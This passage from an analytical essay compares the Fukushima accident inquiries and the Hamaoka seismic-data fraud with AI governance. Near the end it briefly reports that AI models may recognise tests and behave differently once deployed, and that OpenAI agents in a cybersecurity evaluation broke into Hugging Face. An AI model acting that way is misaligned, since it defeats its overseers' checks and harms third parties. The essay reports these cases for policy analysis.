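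By then, the leaked testimony had caused a dispute about the workers. In May 2014 the Asahi Shimbun reported that 650 of the 720 people at the plant had disobeyed Yoshida and fled to Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO nuclear plant about 10 kilometres away. The rival Sankei newspaper saw only confusion in the same passages, according to The Irish Times' *'Fukushima-Gate' tapes deepen dispute over nuclear legacy*. Yoshida had told investigators that he did not ask the workers to go to Daini but thought it perfectly reasonable that they had. The Asahi retracted the story that September and sacked its executive editor, The Japan Times (2014) reported.

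Kaido Yuichi, a lawyer for a group that filed criminal complaints over the accident, objected to the retraction. In a September 2014 paper, Kaido argued that the workers' move went against Yoshida's instructions to wait nearby, and that TEPCO's head office had been planning a final evacuation. Kaido also pointed out that the politicians at the Prime Minister's office all believed TEPCO wanted to leave completely.

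The politicians' agreement is good evidence of what they understood Shimizu to mean, but weaker evidence of what TEPCO planned. TEPCO says that it last updated its evacuation procedure at 3:13 on 15 March, more than an hour before Kan summoned Shimizu, and that the procedure kept the emergency team in place. TEPCO may have discussed what to do if even that team had to leave, which would have been sensible given the state of Unit 2, but that would not mean it had decided to withdraw everyone. The Diet commission's explanation fits the evidence better, and that commission had the advantage of questioning Shimizu, whom the private commission could not interview.

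Most of the workers left soon after Kan's speech. At about 6:10 they heard a loud noise, and a pressure reading at Unit 2 fell to zero. About 20 minutes later, Shimizu ordered everyone but essential staff to leave. About 650 people went and about 70 stayed. Kan's refusal did not prevent the partial evacuation that TEPCO says it had wanted all along.

The private commission also found that the government might have had no legal way to keep workers at the plant. When it asked Kan whether he had told TEPCO's employees to risk their lives, he did not answer directly but said no law could have stopped the company from leaving. A senior METI official said the ministry could not order even its own staff to stay at the risk of death. Members of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, must obey orders, and the government ended up relying on them to direct the spraying of water onto the reactors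 and fuel pools.

### Why SPEEDI did not guide the evacuation

Japan had been developing SPEEDI, a computer system for predicting how radioactive material would spread, since 1984, at a cost of about 12 billion yen. It was meant to help officials decide which areas to evacuate. But it relied on a second system, ERSS, for data on how much radioactive material was escaping, and ERSS could not supply any.

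Officials at the NSC and the science ministry were reluctant to release forecasts made without those data. SPEEDI's results did not officially reach the Kantei's leaders until 23 March. By then the government had evacuated people in circles around the plant, and some evacuees had moved into areas with high radiation.

The private commission thought SPEEDI forecasts based on weather alone could have helped if they had reached the Prime Minister's office, and called the system a "useless possession" because nobody had used it. The Cabinet committee agreed that the forecasts would have been usable. The Diet commission disagreed, finding that without emission data they were not accurate enough to set evacuation zones. It also thought the public had misunderstood an estimate the NSC later released. The NSC had produced it by working backwards from radiation measurements, but many people thought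 the government had had it from the start and withheld it.

The private commission has the better argument on whether the forecasts were worth sharing. The forecasts could not have shown how large a dose to expect, but they could have suggested which direction to avoid, which a circular evacuation zone does not. But better forecasts might not have led to better decisions. The Diet commission found that after 23 March the government took about another month to evacuate some of the badly contaminated areas.

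Fukushima Prefecture ordered people within 2 kilometres of the plant to evacuate, and the central government ordered a 3-kilometre evacuation half an hour later. Neither knew what the other was doing. Only 20 percent of residents in the plant's host town knew about the accident when the second order came at 21:23 on 11 March. NAIIC reports that 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications related to the evacuation. The private commission also criticized the repeated widening of the zone, but thought it might have spared most residents from radiation exposure.

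### The worst-case scenario and "elite panic"

While the government was reassuring the public, Kan secretly asked Kondo Shunsuke, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to work out how bad the accident could get. Kondo's scenario, delivered on 25 March, began with another hydrogen explosion at Unit 1. Rising radiation would force all the workers to leave, so nobody could cool Units 2 and 3 or refill the pool of used fuel at Unit 4. The fuel in that pool would melt, and later the containment vessels of Units 2 and 3 and the other fuel pools would fail.

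If that happened, everyone within 170 kilometres or more might have to relocate, and the government might have to advise people up to 250 kilometres away to do the same. Depending on the wind, it might also have to evacuate the 30 million people of greater Tokyo.

The scenario shows why a full withdrawal was so frightening, because in it the workers' departure led to the later disasters. Kan did not have the scenario when he confronted TEPCO on 15 March, but his speech that morning shows he already feared something similar. Yoshida did too. The Japan Times (2014) reported that he told investigators he had pictured "a catastrophe for eastern Japan."

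The private commission criticized the Prime Minister's office for keeping such fears from the public. It wrote that for a couple of days Kan and other officials worried that publishing radiation levels would cause widespread panic, which gave the impression that they had fallen into a kind of "elite panic." In an elite panic, leaders withhold information because they fear how the public will react.

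On 12 March, Nakamura Koichiro, a senior official at the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told reporters that a core might be melting. He was right, since Unit 1's core had begun to suffer damage the night before. Chief Cabinet Secretary Edano Yukio demanded that NISA clear its updates with the Prime Minister's office, and Nakamura lost his post that evening.

The Diet commission gave a less dramatic explanation for the government's poor communication. It thought the Kantei had cared too much about getting every detail right and too little about releasing information quickly. It also criticized Edano for repeatedly saying that the radiation would have no immediate effect on health, without explaining why people needed to evacuate. Excessive caution could explain some of the delays, but it does not explain Nakamura's removal well, because he had only said a meltdown was possible.

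### Did the Kantei make the accident worse?

The private commission thought most interventions at the plant by the Prime Minister's office were useless or confusing, but it saw some benefit in the joint headquarters and in Kan's refusal to allow a withdrawal. The Diet commission was more critical, saying that the office's intervention had helped make the accident worse and that the government had neglected the public because it was preoccupied with the reactors.

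The Diet commission's charge is hard to reconcile with some of its other findings. It thought no one could control the accident's course after the total loss of power, and it found that the conduct it criticized had no effect on the seawater injection. Its case is stronger on the evacuation and the flow of information. The two commissions disagree less about the reactors themselves than their conclusions suggest.

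The inquiries disagree about the joint headquarters. The Diet commission called its creation "unfathomable," noting that it had no legal authority and arguing that it encouraged TEPCO to give up responsibility for its own plant. The Cabinet committee found that the government received much better information once it had people inside TEPCO's building. That was a real benefit, because for four days the Kantei had often not known what was happening. It is harder to justify crediting Kan for refusing to let TEPCO withdraw, since TEPCO probably had no plan to withdraw.

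The Kantei interfered so much partly because of Kan's temperament. He telephoned junior NISA managers about technical details, and his questioning intimidated many of the officials and advisers around him. But the private commission also found reasons that might have led another prime minister to interfere too. The emergency manuals did not allow for several disasters at once, and nobody had given Kan a practical briefing on them before 15 March. He and his ministers had also lost faith in TEPCO and NISA, feared that the accident would spiral out of control unless they acted, and came to feel that they had no choice but to handle it themselves.

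The Diet commission agreed that there was distrust but thought TEPCO could have prevented much of it by explaining the situation at the plant from the beginning. It also criticized the company for trying to guess what the government wanted instead of making decisions and defending them.

### Proposals for crisis command

The Diet commission wanted clear boundaries, with the operator responsible for everything on the site, including cooling the reactors, and national and local governments responsible for protecting people outside it. It said the government should have a single chain of command with the power to act in an emergency, and that public safety should not depend on the abilities of whoever is prime minister.

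This would have spared Yoshida much interference, but it does not settle what the government should do if the operator cannot cope. The Cabinet committee thought the government should then step in and order the right action. It also wanted officials to be able to get the information they needed without moving into a power company's offices.

The private commission put more emphasis on expertise. It proposed an agency like the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which specializes in coordinating responses to large disasters. Such an agency would at least have had practice in bringing the police, fire services and military together. At Fukushima, TEPCO employees did not give the Self-Defense Forces a map of the plant because they feared breaking security rules. The commission also called for an independent body to advise the prime minister on science and technology, so that a future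 leader would not have to assemble experts in the middle of a crisis.

International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) says that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Prime Minister's office again lacked an effective command structure and the bureaucracy was again slow to switch to emergency mode.

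## What became of the lesson in Japan and in the debate on AI

In September 2012 Japan closed NISA and the NSC and gave their work to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA comes under the environment ministry, which, unlike METI, does not promote nuclear power. In a nuclear emergency the NRA's chairman now judges technical questions about the plant, so a future prime minister should not have to decide whether to pump in seawater.

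The new rules require operators to prepare for damage to a reactor's core and containment vessel, which had been optional, and to upgrade existing plants to meet them. Funabashi and Dickson (2023), in *Fukushima*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, add that designers must now allow for natural hazards expected once in 10,000 years, rather than once in 1,000. Even the new standard might narrowly have failed to cover a wave above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, because by the end of 2010 TEPCO estimated that one would occur slightly less often than once in 10,000 years. The standard is only as reliable as such estimates, which still come from the operators.

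### The "new safety myth"

The foundation's second commission, chaired by Suzuki Kazuto, a scholar of international politics, examined what Japan had learned. Suzuki had analysed the structure of the safety myth for the first inquiry, according to Funabashi's foreword to the second commission's review. In that review, published in 2021, Suzuki concluded that the new rules had created a "new safety myth."

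Suzuki blamed what he called "homework" regulation, a term he took from Shiina Tsuyoshi, who had worked in the Diet commission's secretariat. The regulator sets requirements, the operator meets them, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. The requirements may be the strictest in the world, but they cover only what the regulator has thought of. He thinks the new myth is the public's trust that the NRA has thought of everything. The old guideline on station blackouts shows the risk, since designers could follow it fully and still leave a plant unprepared for a long power failure.

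Suzuki thought homework regulation also discouraged operators from doing more than they had to. Industry executives told the review that once a plant met the requirements, neither the companies nor the NRA saw a need to go further. At least one of these executives worked for TEPCO, which had an obvious interest in lighter rules. Suzuki's example of evacuation planning is less open to that objection. Local governments write a manual, submit a plan and pass, but the plan may be little help in an accident the manual does not cover.

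He also complained that the NRA had turned independence into isolation. The Diet commission had found that the utilities captured the old regulators, so the new one kept its distance. George Apostolakis, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 2010 to 2014, told the review that the NRA had isolated itself to prove its independence. He thought this explained why its rules were so strict, and said they were "really killing the industry." Charles Casto, who led the American commission's team in Japan after the accident, said that in an emergency American regulators stop regulating and help the operator get what it needs, and that neither NISA nor the NRA had learned to do this.

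Tanaka Shunichi, the NRA's first chairman (not the Tanaka who sat on the Diet commission), defended the regulator's distance from operators. He told the review that private talks with operators would make the public suspicious, so all talks should be in the open. He said operators "couldn't say anything peculiar" with the public watching, and if the meetings became a formality, people would notice and both sides would lose credibility.

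Suzuki replied that an operator the public does not trust can hardly ask in public for a cheaper or more sensible regulation. He also cited press reports that NRA members had settled a policy on volcanic ash privately before their public session. If the reports are right, the NRA broke Tanaka's rule, but that does not show the rule is wrong.

Suzuki wanted Japan to adopt goal-based regulation, which he called "objective-driven." The regulator would set a goal, such as protecting residents from harm in an accident, and the operator would decide how to reach it. The regulator would then check the result and license the plant. One of his models was American nuclear regulation, although it also contains many detailed requirements. The other was Japan's Financial Services Agency, which checks that banks meet minimum standards and also discusses future risks with them.

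Goal-based regulation would make use of what operators know, and TEPCO's engineers knew more about the tsunami risk than the regulators' rules required. But before 2011 Japan left severe-accident measures to the operators' discretion, and TEPCO did too little. Goal-based regulation would differ from the old system only if the regulator could tell a good plan from a bad one. Suzuki went further than his argument needed when he wrote that regulators should not place "maximum value on preventing accidents."

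Funabashi and Dickson also write of a new safety myth, but mean something else by it. They argue that the rules are now up to date but too expensive to follow, with safety work at Japan's plants expected to cost more than 6 trillion yen. The complaint may be fair, but it does not seem to describe a myth, since a rule can be too expensive without anyone holding a false belief.

### What happened at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Hamaoka

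In January 2026 TEPCO restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after the reactor had been idle for 14 years. Yamaguchi Yukio's *Fukushima Now (30)* (2026), an article for an anti-nuclear group, reports that TEPCO shut it down within days because of problems with the control rods, among other things. A second attempt in February failed because of a faulty neutron detector, and the reactor started again on 14 February. Critics can take the false starts as a sign that TEPCO was not ready, but they also show the company stopping a reactor when something looked wrong. The Diet commission had accused the industry of being determined to avoid such shutdowns.

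The plant has better equipment than Fukushima Daiichi had. Mari Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, lists filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions among the additions. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports that TEPCO must wait over a year longer than planned to run Unit 7 because it is behind schedule in building a counter-terrorism facility. Funabashi and Dickson put the cost of one such facility at 50 to 120 billion yen. The delay supports their point about expense, but it is also good evidence that the utilities have not captured the NRA as they did its predecessors.

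Public opinion has also become more favourable to restarting reactors. Yamaguchi Yukio compares two polls run by different newspapers. In June 2013, 58 percent opposed restarts and 28 percent supported them, while in December 2025, 21 percent were opposed and 48 percent in favour. Suzuki's argument requires people to believe that the NRA has thought of everything, but the polls do not show whether they believe this, and they may simply want cheaper electricity.

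The Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, is a harder test for the NRA. It stands where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and its owner, Chubu Electric, shut it down in 2011 at the government's request. To restart Units 3 and 4, the company had to estimate the strongest shaking they might face. It told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. But its employees had first picked the set they wanted, then chosen 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

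A panel of outside lawyers confirmed this in September 2026. It found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026) explains that the panel lacked the records to judge the other 17. The NRA had noticed nothing wrong and, in September 2023, after nine years of review, had accepted the company's figure of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.

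The panel found that the manipulation had begun by 2012. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that staff felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart, and that those managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021. The NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower only in February 2025. Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026) reports that the NRA's chairman, Yamanaka Shinsuke, called the company's actions "clear misconduct" and said the screening would have to start again. Chubu Electric has withdrawn its applications, and its president and chairman have resigned, but ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) says the company intends to apply again.

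Hamaoka supports part of Suzuki's argument. Chubu Electric treated an estimate of danger as an exam to pass, and the NRA's approval gave that estimate undeserved authority. According to CBC News' *「独自の正当化理論が存在していた」* (2026), the investigators found that some staff had their own "justification theory," so these staff may not have thought they were endangering anyone. But goal-based regulation would have given them more freedom, and the NRA would still have had to rely on their calculations.

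Tanaka's case for openness also looks weaker. The NRA makes nearly all its dealings with utilities public, but an observer could not have known how Chubu Electric chose its 20 waves. After the whistleblower came forward, the NRA kept the matter quiet for months, partly to protect that person, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). This exception seems reasonable, and it shows that openness cannot be a regulator's only safeguard.

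Independent calculation would have been a better check. On 24 November 2026 Tatsumi Kotaro, a Communist member of the Diet, asked the NRA to run its own analyses to prevent another such case. The NRA declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Akahata. Such checks would take staff and time, but the NRA spent nine years on its review without them and still accepted a figure it could not trust.

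The manipulation may not have begun with homework regulation. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said it may have started after an earthquake in August 2009, when the shaking at Hamaoka's Unit 5 partly exceeded the level it was designed for. If so, it predates the NRA. The case also contrasts uncomfortably with TEPCO, whose civil engineers had pressed their managers to accept an alarming estimate. At Chubu Electric, a former head of nuclear civil engineering must return half of two years' salary over the scandal, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

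### Fukushima as a warning about AI

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply the lesson of Fukushima to companies building the most advanced AI. They say that Japan's nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted while companies followed formal procedures. They fear that AI companies could repeat this pattern, especially when they use their strongest systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

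They take the idea from the researchers Juraku and Sugawara, and their nuclear case study does not draw on the private commission, but the two accounts are similar. TEPCO's decision in 2008 to send the tsunami forecast away for more study is a good example of strategic overlooking, and nobody had to believe in absolute safety to make it.

Kierans and colleagues want companies to document how they weigh risks and why they accept them. They also suggest that a federal body could certify good practice, with a cap on liability as the reward. Chubu Electric documented its method at Hamaoka, but the documents were false, which is a reason for caution about the first proposal. Japan's experience with liability is also discouraging, since no-fault liability did not persuade TEPCO to protect Fukushima Daiichi from a large tsunami. Suzuki adds that the law left it unclear how far the government would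 share the cost of a very large accident, which may have weakened liability as a deterrent.

Fukushima is not a standard reference in research on AI governance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and did not discuss the accident. Much of this literature draws on the early history of the bomb, arms races and treaties, while a newer group of studies draws on safety regulation in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways, because it is software, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about its risks. But she argues that a comparison can still be useful as a warning about what not to do. Fukushima is more useful as that kind of warning than as a model for regulators.

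### The argument over self-regulation

After a White House meeting at the end of September 2026, leading AI executives said they had committed to regulate themselves, "as opposed to submitting to government rules," in the words of Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026). Their measures included internal controls and the use of outside analysts. The article also cites David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies did not take safety nearly seriously enough. He wanted them to work like the aviation or nuclear industry, with layers of safeguards so that one human error could not lead to disaster.

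Fukushima Daiichi had layers of backup power too, but a single flood knocked out several of them at once. Layers help only if the same event cannot defeat all of them. Robinson warns that AI models are getting better at recognizing tests and may behave differently once in use. If several safeguards all depend on how a model behaves in tests, a model that can spot a test might get past all of them.

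Bhardwaj took a more hopeful view of the nuclear industry in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026). He argued that AI companies are "hostages of one another," since one firm's recklessness can push the others to follow, and that they could learn from an industry that managed to regulate itself. He probably had in mind the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

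If that is the model, it offers little support for the White House promise. The institute works alongside a federal regulator that licenses reactors and can shut them down, and Bhardwaj himself calls the question of government regulation essential. Japan's experience also casts doubt on the idea that a shared fate makes companies careful. Its utilities did share a fate, since one company's accident led to the shutdown of every reactor in the country within 14 months. Yet before the accident they had used their common lobby to resist stricter rules.

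*浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (Wakasugi, 2026), a software engineer's notes on the panel's report, says that neither Chubu Electric's reviewers from outside the responsible department nor its internal hotline worked. A report to a government regulator with the power to halt the restart finally exposed the manipulation.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The most obvious difference is that AI companies do not promise absolute safety. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Japan's utilities would never have said anything similar about their reactors. In the autumn of 2026, the closest equivalent to the utilities' old assurances came from President Trump, who opposed government regulation of AI and called talk of its dangers a "hoax."

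A company risks much less by giving a general warning than a specific one, though. If TEPCO admitted a flaw in a particular plant, it might face demands to close it. An AI company can say that the technology might end in catastrophe and carry on working, but if it says that its newest model is unsafe, it may have to withdraw the model while its competitors sell theirs. None of the writers on AI above makes this distinction, but the private commission's argument probably applies best here. AI companies also still judge most of their own safeguards. Kierans and colleagues point out that checking a system's safety falls largely to its developer or to evaluators hired to test the finished product.

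An AI company that reports a safety test chooses the questions, the settings and the number of attempts. It could pick a flattering result and present it as typical, much as Chubu Electric did with its seismic wave for the Hamaoka plant, and an outsider who saw only the final score would be unable to tell.

Suzuki's goal-based regulation would be harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. A nuclear regulator can state its goal in terms of radiation and people harmed. Robinson says the AI industry has not managed to define alignment, its term for training AI to respect human values. A regulator cannot easily check progress toward an undefined goal. The alternative, a detailed list of requirements, may be out of date before companies have met it.

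Outside investigators have already studied one serious AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning, which it could hardly have done without records from OpenAI. METR was therefore much better placed to find out what had happened inside the system than the private commission, with which TEPCO had refused to cooperate.

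The private commission was better placed to ask why people had not prepared, whereas METR's investigation mainly examined what the agents had done. Neither body could force a company to cooperate. The details of the 2008 tsunami briefing at TEPCO emerged only through the courts. An AI company could share its technical logs freely and still withhold its equivalent of that briefing.
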